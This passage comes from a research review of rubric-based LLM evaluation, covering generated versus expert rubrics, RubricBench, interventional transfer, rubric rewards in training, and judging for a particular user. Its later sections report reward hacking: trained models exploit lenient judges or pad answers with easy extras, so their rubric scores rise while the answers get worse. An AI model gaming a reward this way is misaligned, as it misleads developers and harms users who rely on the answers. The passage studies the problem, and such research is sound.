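*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used HealthBench to test whether specific criteria help a judge. Small Qwen models compared a physician's answer with a deliberately bad one, using no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared across many queries, or the physicians' criteria for that query. The query's own criteria gave the highest accuracy. With the coarser criteria, the judges often marked both answers as satisfactory and couldn't separate them. This is good evidence that generic criteria can miss poor fit, but the bad answers were extreme. A model wrote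 each one to satisfy criteria from unrelated queries, so specific criteria were almost bound to expose them.

### What experts, users and models ask for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that different people and models wrote for the same requests. The study recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian, nutritionist or tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in one field, and five models wrote criteria for all six requests across both fields.

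One request came from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel condition. A dietitian wanted the answer to set a fluid target in ounces by dividing her weight in pounds by two. A lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease and its effects. A model wrote the criterion "clear, actionable dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease", which mostly repeats the request, so nearly any answer that mentions her age and condition could pass. The dietitian's criterion gives the judge a number to check, like the 7.5 ml in the painkiller example. A precise criterion can still be wrong, though, and this rule came from one practitioner.

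More generally, experts drew on professional knowledge that was not in the prompt, lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and models' criteria stayed close to the prompt's wording. Sometimes the criteria conflicted. For a student partway through an equation, a teacher wanted the response to stop after the first hint. A model's criterion was to break down the next steps, so a judge using that criterion would reward an answer that did the student's work.

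The models were from 2024 or earlier and were given minimal instructions, so better prompting might narrow the gap. Both experts and lay users also added criteria after reading some outputs, as discussed in "Judging for a particular user".

### Having a model write the criteria

Few developers can spend 28 hours on every prompt, so many have a model write the rubric. TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example. *RubricArmor* (2026) groups it with methods that prompt a model to turn a request's requirements directly into a checklist.

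Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, reproduce a detailed prompt for this kind of method. Its worked example is a request for five concise, professional bullet points on the benefits of hydration, with no brands of water. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model breaks the request into explicit, implicit, stylistic and negative requirements.
2. It sorts them into hard constraints, the core task, optional matters of style, and pitfalls.
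3. It rewrites each one as a single question, such as whether the response has exactly five points or avoids naming brands.
4. The judge marks each answer as meeting or failing every item and gives a short reason.
5. The judge picks a winner on the basis of those marks.

No step involves finding out who will read the five points or why. A leaflet for kidney patients and a poster for a gym would get the same checklist, though some kidney patients have to limit how much they drink.

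This prompt is a version of the method in *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gets more information from examples. The original method shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for criteria that explain the difference. It keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer, then trains a second model on the rubrics it keeps, so that the second model can write rubrics from a prompt alone. The criteria should distinguish answers better than a restated prompt would, but they reflect the preferences of the people or models that ranked the training answers.

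RubricRAG finds past queries similar to the new one and shows the model the criteria experts wrote for them. For HealthBench, Dhole and Agichtein gave a model 20 similar queries with the physicians' criteria. By a rough measure of similarity, the share of physicians' criteria with no counterpart in the generated rubric fell from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between scores based on the generated rubrics and scores based on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Random examples raised it only to 0.47, so the similarity of the queries mattered.

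In one case, a woman in labor at a small rural health post asks what to do about complications. The physicians' criteria include raising her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. Without examples, the model wrote broader criteria about arranging transfer and recognizing danger signs.

The model's rubric also has a fault that Dhole and Agichtein don't discuss. Five of its ten criteria have negative points, but all five describe good behavior. An answer loses 4 points if it "does not downplay the urgency of complications". The scoring adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and finish with 0. Such errors may help explain why physicians' own answers averaged −0.04 on rubrics generated without examples and 0.37 on the physicians' rubrics. On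 rubrics generated with similar examples, the average was 0.41, close to that on the physicians' rubrics, but the generated rubrics tended to count the same requirement twice, by rewarding advice to transfer the patient and also penalizing its absence.

### Accuracy with and without a human rubric

RubricBench measures how much the source of the rubric matters. It has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections, each with a label for the better answer. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

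- The request combined several requirements, stated or unstated.
- The worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Models judging the pair made at least two kinds of reasoning error.

Two people then wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with one it wrote itself, and with the human-written one.

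| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human rubric beat the generated one by 22 to 28 points for every judge. For the five judges that already scored above 50%, a generated rubric added less than 5 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it had generated.

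Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance, which follows from how the researchers chose the pairs. If the worse answer is often longer and better formatted, a judge that slightly favors length and formatting will get many comparisons wrong that it would get right on ordinary prompts.

The gap seems to come mainly from the criteria rather than from how well the judge applies them. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two people picked the better answer 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with 4 and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria chosen at random from each human rubric.

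Sun and colleagues nearly matched the performance of human rubrics without using one. They had a model examine thousands of pairs of preferred and rejected answers and propose criteria that distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They pooled these criteria and trained a small program to select six for each new prompt and weight them, given only the prompt. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with the human rubrics.

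That is a strong result, but it may be weak evidence that the method captures individual purposes. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed overlapping text, but both sets could still reflect the same raters' habits. The requirements that decide these pairs may also recur across many prompts, in which case a good shared list is enough. Neither explanation suggests that the method would identify a particular reader as a software engineer.

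### Missing criteria and unmatched ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones item by item. The table covers TICK, OpenRubrics, CheckEval, RocketEval and Auto-Rubric. Unlike RocketEval and Auto-Rubric, CheckEval starts from broad criteria that people selected.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria matching none |
|---|---|---|---|
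| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The missing criteria are the more serious problem because a judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in its rubric, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. Even the best method missed nearly half of what people thought essential.

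The last column, which Zhang and colleagues call a "hallucination rate", is harder to interpret because an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. Their rule counts two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a sensible but slightly broader criterion doesn't count. The human rubrics are also short by design. If a human rubric has five items and each matches one of OpenRubrics' 15.4, 68% of the generated items will still match nothing. This difference in length accounts for most of OpenRubrics' 72.6%, but it doesn't explain TICK's rate, because TICK's lists are nearly as short as the human ones.

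A separate check suggests that most generated criteria are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the request, from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 for generated criteria and 3.83 for human ones. Generated rubrics therefore seem to fail more by omitting the decisive requirement than by including irrelevant or invented ones. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), covered in the next section, tests whether editing an answer to meet a generated rubric improves it.

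### Two reversed verdicts

A few bad criteria can still reverse a verdict. In one RubricBench case, a user asks for generic Java code to convert queries from SQL, a language for databases made of tables, to MongoDB, which stores data as documents. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic because many SQL features have no simple equivalent in MongoDB.

The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists requiring one tool when several would work as a standard fault in rubrics.

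One answer presents a partial converter as complete. The other covers a defined subset and states its limits. The second answer scores higher under the human rubric, but the first scores higher under the generated rubric because it appears complete. A developer who relied on the first answer might discover the missing cases only when a query failed.

In the other case, the user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to identify the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating from guessed values. The generated rubric checks only whether the arithmetic is right given whatever the answer assumes, so it scores an answer that assumes 3% above one that asks for the rate.

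The assumption matters a great deal. For a single deposit with interest added once a year, the final amount is

120,000 × (1 + r)³⁰,

which is about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%. Perfect arithmetic can't tell the user which of these applies. As with other clarifying questions, a rubric that looks for a finished result has no way to reward the more useful reply.

### Judges misapply correct criteria

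With the human rubrics, the judges still picked the wrong answer in at least 15% of the pairs. Some of these errors came from ignoring the rubric. For a programming request about spacing planets in a game, the rubric required a complete function that the user could paste in as a replacement. One answer supplied this function, while the other supplied only a patch. The judge noted that the patch failed the requirement, but it treated the requirement as one quality among several and chose the patch for its better diagnosis and explanation.

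Judges can also get the weights wrong when they have no explicit rubric. *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step* (Xie, Gwizdz and Feng, 2025) describes judges that reject an answer about a software feature because it omits a release date. The researchers told judges to sort the facts in a reference answer into critical, supporting and trivial, and not to penalize missing trivial facts. Across 192 questions about software documentation, agreement with people rose from 86% to an average of 92%. The comparison is weak because the 86% came from a different judge model as well as different instructions.

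A script can make part of this decision instead of the judge. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes that an examiner write or approve the criteria, a model mark each one, and ordinary code add up the points. The judge then can't mark a criterion as failed and disregard that failure in the final verdict.

However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that a plain weighted sum gives false credit when one criterion depends on another. An answer that told the parent to give 75 ml of painkiller instead of 7.5 ml could still score 6/11, or 0.55, for its other advice. A safer script would reject any answer that fails a must-have before adding up the rest.

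Some rubrics don't settle which answer is better. For a question about hydration, both answers met every criterion, and the judge invented another one to break the tie. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) builds a test around this problem. In one example, two answers correctly compare 66 with 11, but only the first is complete and only the second is concise. The rubric doesn't rank completeness against concision, so a judge that follows it should decline to name a winner. The purpose behind the prompt could decide it, since a pupil may need the full comparison and someone checking a sum may want only the result.

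Judges can misgrade even a single yes-or-no item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes cases where they overlook part of a criterion or add a condition of their own. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges had particular trouble checking format and whether a response kept up an assigned persona. A script can check many format rules more reliably, but it can't judge whether an explanation sounds like a patient teacher.

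The wording of a criterion also matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the criteria, without the answers. Some of this predictability may be harmless, because some requirements are easier to meet than others.

### Models applying their own criteria

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether a judge understands a rubric that it wrote itself, using a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text: open-ended conversation, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then scored texts with its own criteria, once with sample scores to guide it and once without. The criteria were for a whole task rather than a single prompt, so the results show how models use their own criteria but not how well they infer a particular user's purpose.

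In Siro and colleagues' study, the models scored fairly consistently across the two rounds. Averaged over all models and datasets, the correlation between rounds was 0.71 with the models' own criteria and 0.76 with human criteria. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that models understand their own criteria better than human ones.

Models that scored consistently also didn't always agree with humans or with each other. When the models applied human criteria, their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with human scores for conversation, but between −0.09 and 0.30 for biomedical summaries. When several models applied criteria from GPT-4o or Llama to the biomedical summaries, they barely agreed with one another, even on familiar criteria such as coherence. Checking whether a judge repeats its verdict is therefore a poor test of a rubric in a specialized field.

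### Human rubrics are also one reading of the prompt

The human rubric has been the standard so far, but its writers also had to guess the purpose. Someone who asks about savings might be happy with a table of results at rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, followed by a question about the actual rate. That answer would probably fail the human criterion against calculating from guessed values, even though it could be more useful than only asking for the rate.

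RubricBench's process makes this more likely. The senior reviewer kept only criteria that both writers agreed on, and removed subjective or ambiguous ones. That makes the rubrics more reliable, but it also removes requirements that only some users have. If the prompt were just "Explain DNA", two careful writers would have no reason to ask for comparisons with programming, so the rubric would miss what the software engineers need, just as a generic judge would.

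Expert criteria can also be inconsistent. In the HealthBench case about labor, one criterion gives 7 points for advising that light pressure may help in a prolonged labor, and another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A careful physician may see a distinction, but a judge could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence.

RubricBench's accuracy figures don't resolve the objection, because the labels come from existing datasets rather than from people who used the answers. They do show that the human rubrics reflect more than one writer's taste, since two other people applying them reached the labelled verdict 92% of the time. The SQL case doesn't depend on taste either, because a converter that falsely claims to cover everything is a worse tool for almost any user.

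In a rubric, the guess about the purpose is at least written down, so the user can correct it before any scoring. Someone who only needs to convert simple SQL queries could quickly delete the requirement for a particular library. Most people would probably change something, as most users in Peng's larger test did when shown the tool's description of their request.

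## Whether meeting a generated rubric improves an answer

Developers with a generated rubric usually want to raise their scores on it by rewording a prompt, switching models or training a model on the rubric. Higher scores help users only if answers that meet more of the generated criteria are better. Researchers usually check a generated rubric by comparing its criteria or scores with those from an expert's rubric, but this doesn't test whether meeting the generated criteria improves an answer.

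### Comparing the wording or the scores

*Semantic matching* compares the criteria themselves. Dhole and Agichtein have a model rate the similarity of each generated criterion to each expert one, from 0 for unrelated to 9 for the same meaning. Each criterion's score is its highest rating against any criterion in the other rubric. The average score of the expert criteria measures how much of the expert rubric the generated one covers, and that of the generated criteria measures how much of the generated rubric has an expert counterpart. F1 combines the two averages into one score from 0 to 1.

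Two criteria can be similar in meaning but differ in how useful they are. In the painkiller example, "explains that the dose depends on the child's weight" resembles "gives the dose as 7.5 ml", but an answer that explains the principle may still not tell the parent how much to put in the syringe. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) illustrates a similar problem, in which comparing the text of two rubrics favors one, but the other leads to a better answer. The similarity score also depends on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues got an F1 of about 0.5 with Dhole and Agichtein's prompt. It fell as low as 0.1 when a match required that meeting one criterion logically guarantees meeting the other.

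*Score correlation* compares how the generated and expert rubrics rank the same set of answers, regardless of how the rubrics are worded. *GenRubric* (2026) measures this for 700 queries in health, finance, law and research, using answers from eight models to each query. Rubrics from its best rubric writer had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the expert rubrics.

A generated rubric's scores can correlate highly with an expert rubric's even when the generated rubric omits one of the expert criteria. Suppose eight models answer the painkiller question and none of them works out that the dose is 7.5 ml. The expert criterion for the dose lowers all eight scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on the ranking. A generated rubric without that criterion could then rank the answers exactly as the expert rubric does. Skalnes and colleagues construct an example in which the correlation is at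 least 0.95, yet editing the answers to satisfy the generated rubric raises the expert score by only 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also repeated Dhole and Agichtein's test of whether a rubric scores a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one. Even the expert rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time, partly because the bad answers were often not very bad. When eight models wrote bad answers by Dhole and Agichtein's method, the answers lost between 9% and 37% of the expert criteria they would otherwise have met.

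### Interventional transfer

Skalnes and colleagues propose a more direct test, called *interventional transfer*. A model edits an answer until it passes, or fails, every item of either the generated rubric or the expert's, changing as little else as possible. A judge then counts the changes on the other rubric. If the generated rubric covers what the expert cares about, an answer edited to satisfy it should also meet more of the expert's criteria than it did before.

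For an edit meant to pass, the score is the net number of criteria gained on the other rubric, divided by the number the original answer missed. For an edit meant to fail, it is the net number lost, divided by the number the original answer met. If the other rubric has n criteria, of which the answer meets m₀ before the edit and m₁ after it, then

Q⁺ = (m₁ − m₀) / (n − m₀) for edits meant to pass,

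Q⁻ = (m₀ − m₁) / m₀ for edits meant to fail.

Suppose an answer to the painkiller question says how often to repeat the dose and when to call a doctor. The generated rubric has items for both, as well as for explaining that the dose depends on weight and warning about other medicines with the same ingredient. The table shows what happens on an expert rubric with four criteria.

| Expert criterion | Original answer | Edited to pass generated rubric | Edited to fail generated rubric |
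|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 7.5 ml | No | No | No |
| Gives the minimum time between doses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warns about other medicines with the same ingredient | No | Yes | No |
| Explains when to call a doctor | Yes | Yes | No |

The edit meant to pass gives Q⁺ = (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, and the edit meant to fail gives Q⁻ = (2 − 0)/2 = 1. The 0.5 overstates the generated rubric's value, because the parent still doesn't know how much to give. The formula counts every criterion equally, regardless of the points the expert assigned. It also counts net changes, so an edit that newly meets one expert criterion and breaks another scores zero.

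### What happened when a model edited its answers

Skalnes and colleagues applied the test to 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes, leaving out the benchmark's hardest subset. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and made the edits. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 each wrote a rubric for every question from the conversation alone, instructed to cover everything a physician would care about. Gemini 3.8 Flash marked each answer three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. For a benchmark with many questions, they add up the gains or losses across all questions before dividing.

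| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Lost 55–70% of the expert criteria previously met |
| Fail every expert criterion | Lost 40–65% of the generated criteria previously met |
| Pass every generated criterion | Gained 11% of the missed expert criteria with Opus-5's rubrics, and no significant gain with the others |
| Pass every expert criterion | Gained significantly only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

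An answer that met every item in Opus-5's rubric still missed about nine in ten of the expert criteria it had missed before. Meeting Qwen's rubrics produced no gain. Opus-5 differed significantly from Qwen but not from DeepSeek, so the study doesn't establish that Opus-5 writes the best rubrics. The older measures revealed little of this. All three rubric writers scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on semantic matching, score correlation and the test with bad answers, and most of the differences between them were not significant.

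The researchers then edited the original answer to change whether it met one generated criterion at a time. Editing a failing answer to pass the criterion left its results on the expert rubric unchanged in 82–87% of cases, while editing a passing answer to fail it left them unchanged in 47–57%.

One likely reason is that the answer already meets the obvious requirements. A capable model includes the obvious warnings, and both the rubric writer and the physician list them, so removing them lowers both scores. The requirements that the answer misses are less obvious, and the two rubrics tend to name different ones. The similarity ratings fit this explanation. Generated criteria that the answer already passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 out of 9 to their closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those it failed. The rubric writer also saw only the same conversation as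 the answering model, so it may have overlooked the same needs.

But the edits weren't equally large. Making an answer fail a whole generated rubric changed 339 words on average and left the answer at 42% of its original length, while making it pass changed only 78 words. Deleting more than half of a medical answer will remove many things a physician wanted, whichever rubric guided the deletion. Edits for single criteria were much closer in size (63 words to fail, 29 to pass), and the asymmetry in their effects remained, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Deleting the same amount of text at random would show how much length explains.

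### Detecting a decline and steering an improvement

A generated rubric can therefore be useful for detecting when answers get worse and still be a poor target to optimize. Suppose a developer shortens a medical assistant's instructions to save money, and its average score on generated rubrics falls sharply. The answers have probably lost something physicians value. If the developer instead adds instructions until the score rises, these results give little reason to expect physicians to prefer the new answers.

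Most of the evidence that the alarm works comes from answers that failed every item at once, but a real decline may affect a single fact. If an update made the assistant tell the parent to give 75 ml instead of 7.5 ml, a generated rubric that only checks whether the answer explains dosing by weight would give the same score as before.

The test also covers only one medical benchmark. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they edited answers from most other models, but not when they edited answers from Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Models both edited the answers and judged the results, so a clumsy edit could hide an improvement that a careful writer would have achieved, and a lenient judge could miss that an edit made an answer worse.

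The test also takes the expert rubric as the standard, although that rubric too is only one reading of what the user needs. An edit that added a useful explanation no physician had thought to require would count as no gain. The 11% therefore measures agreement with one expert's list, and the benefit to a patient could be larger or smaller.

### Training on rubrics

Other researchers report that generated rubrics do improve models. They use rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

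*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of reward for training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on HealthBench prompts. It tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts using the physicians' criteria.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
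| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The generated rubrics that beat the human ones came from a model that had read a reference answer. Rubrics generated without a reference answer did about as well as showing the judge the reference answer and asking for a rating. Using a better model to write the rubrics narrowed the gap, and those GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%. In the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues also tried one list of generic criteria for every prompt. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and they think this is because it missed what each prompt required.

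*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used human experts to test whether training on generated rubrics improved a model's research plans. A model extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, wrote a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan based on the paper. The model being trained saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of it graded its plans against the rubric. Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated 84% of the requirements as necessary.

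The experts also judged the trained model's plans harder to carry out. Those plans won only 44% of comparisons on how clear they were to execute and 36% on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, so the overall preference is an expert's prediction of usefulness. A student with a month and one computer might do better with the simpler plan.

Generic criteria helped here. The grader checked each part of a plan against seven of them, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws, as well as against the requirements from the paper. In a smaller experiment, the trained model satisfied 29.7% of rubric items with both kinds of criteria, 20.9% with only the generic criteria and 19.8% with only the paper's requirements. A prompt-specific rubric may list what a plan must contain without checking whether those parts are done well.

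### Rubrics built from the mistakes in sample answers

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to find the criteria that a single draft misses. Their method has three stages:

1. A model writes five draft rubrics after reading the prompt and sample answers from a strong model. The method keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from a weaker model's.
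2. It adds criteria from the unused drafts and from any requirement in the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover. It also has a model write poor answers that the rubric might let through, and an answer that satisfies the whole rubric. A separate reviewer, who doesn't see the rubric, looks for faults and omissions, which become new criteria.
3. It removes criteria that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the strong one, and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

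The second and third stages can then run again. Writing an answer that satisfies the whole rubric and checking what is still missing resembles interventional transfer, except that a model rather than an expert identifies what is missing. In the first round, the additions from poor answers and from this check raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.395.

After two rounds, the correlation averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method, and was 0.388 on HealthBench. Training Qwen3.5-9B with these rubrics raised its score on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts by 20.5% relative to its starting score. Its final score was 4.5% higher than that of the model trained with the rival's rubrics, and it still scored higher when two other judges rescored the answers. The published scores from those two judges don't include the starting model,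 so the 20.5% gain is based only on scores from the judge that also supplied the training reward.

Rubricon's HealthBench rubrics also drew on an example answer written by an expert. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review the finished rubrics.

### Whether the results conflict

The training and editing experiments differ in what the rubric writer knew, so the training results don't refute the editing results. In most of the successful training experiments, the writer had information that the answering model lacked, such as a reference answer, a published paper or sample answers with visible mistakes. In the editing experiment, the writer produced the rubrics from the conversation alone.

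The starting models also differ. A small model omits many things that any rubric writer would list, so meeting a generated rubric can fix real faults. GPT-5.6-Terra probably had fewer of these faults. Training can also teach a habit that carries over to new questions, such as asking about symptoms, while an edit changes one answer. These differences could explain why Gunjal and colleagues saw some benefit even without reference answers, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

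Some of the reported gains may also be smaller than they look. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward and to score the trained models in their main evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with the same judge and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. Early in training on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. At least some of the benefit is real, because Gunjal and colleagues' models improved on a multiple-choice science test, where a lenient judge can't raise the score much.

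The benefit of training on a rubric can also depend on how long training runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a model throughout training with both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger one. On HealthBench's hard questions, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Goel and colleagues saw a similar split after about step 120 and used the model from step 100. Yang and colleagues reduced the later decline by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one easy item.

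### When the expert score rises and the answer gets worse

A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric omits what makes an answer bad. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a much more accurate judge, then had three leading models compare its medical answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost about 3 for conciseness, 1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

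In those rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something. A model can earn these points by adding facts, warnings and headings, and a rubric writer can't list every way the additions might mislead readers or obscure the main message. Here, judging by generic qualities revealed a fault that the prompt-specific criteria missed. But the judges without a rubric could also have been wrong, since some patients may want the longer answer.

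*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it checks the result against a second set of physicians' criteria. Training a small Qwen model on generated rubrics raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on HealthBench's *consensus criteria*, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

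The researchers attribute much of the fall to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Cutting the answers' length by 42% didn't restore the consensus score. The researchers also tried grouping the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure such as delaying urgent care. This raised the consensus score to 36.8 and the ordinary score to 35.0, both higher than with separate points, but the consensus score was still well below the untrained model's.

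This result weakens any claim that rests on the ordinary HealthBench score alone, including those for *Rubrics as Rewards* and Rubricon. Their models may also have become better at the main decision, but we can't tell from that score. Interventional transfer has the same weakness when it counts expert criteria equally, since an edit could make an answer meet three more minor criteria but no longer meet the one the patient needed.

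A combined experiment could settle more of the disagreement. Researchers could take the rubrics from one of the successful training studies, edit the starting model's answers to satisfy them, and measure the gains on both the ordinary and the consensus criteria. If the rubrics that improved the edited answers most also produced the best trained models, developers could use the editing test, which takes much less compute than training, to reject a bad rubric before training on it.

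## Judging for a particular user

If a software engineer and a biology student both type "Explain DNA", a rubric based only on the prompt applies the same criteria to both answers. This is true even when careful people write the rubric, as in RubricBench.

To find out what a particular user needs, a developer can give the judge a profile of that user, infer requirements from the user's behavior, or let the user write and revise the criteria.

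### Judging with a user's history

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared judges with the people who had held the conversations. They recruited 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, to plan meals, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant. Each task came with a background, but participants were to follow their own needs and aim for a plan they could realistically use.

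After each conversation, participants scored every reply from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the reply gave some inspiration but too little detail, a 4 meant it helped but could be better, and a 5 meant no better reply was obvious. For scores of 3 or lower, they also chose a reason, such as "unusable in practice". The 8,060 scored replies averaged 4.23, and 15.6% of them scored 3 or lower.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model. Before judging a user's travel conversations, it read the same user's scored conversations about the other kinds of task and summarized what separated the replies this user had scored 3 from those scored 4, and the 4s from the 5s. The summary also included the user's average score and preferred format. After the judge scored the travel conversations, a script adjusted its scores to match the spread of the user's earlier ones. The generic judges used the same model without any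 information about the user.

| Method | Rank correlation with users' scores | F1 for disappointing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Generic judge with scored examples | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Generic judge with a pass-or-fail rubric | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| User's score for the most similar earlier reply | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Here F1 combines the share of disappointing replies that a method caught with the share of its warnings that were right. A method that flagged every reply would catch all the disappointing ones, and about 15.6% of its warnings would be right, which gives

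F1 = 2 × 0.156 × 1 / (0.156 + 1) = 0.27.

The generic judges therefore did little or no better than a method that flags everything.

The history clearly helped, but perhaps by showing how high each user tends to score rather than what the user wanted. Copying the user's score for the most similar earlier reply, without assessing the new one, ranked replies almost as well as the judge did. Some people give higher scores than others, and any method that accounts for this will correlate better with the scores of the 90 test users. Subtracting each user's average score before the comparison would remove that advantage. The judge had a bigger lead over the copying method in identifying disappointing replies, which suggests that it also learned something about what each person objects to.

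Even so, a correlation of 0.37 is weak. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Wang and colleagues recommend using the method to screen models before a study with real users, not to replace one. The history also came from other kinds of task, so it could show that somebody likes exact prices or short lists, but not whether their next trip is a honeymoon or a work visit.

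### Rewards for mentioning the user

A profile can also lead the judge to reward answers just for repeating it. An answer might open with "As a software engineer, you'll appreciate this" and then give the ordinary textbook account of DNA. The crossed test described earlier therefore needs outputs that don't name their audience.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) measured this effect in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They extracted attributes of real users, such as "prefers bullet points", from past conversations, and three paid raters decided which attributes mattered for a new prompt. Five models then each wrote one generic answer and one that used the relevant attributes. The raters and the same five models compared the two answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized).

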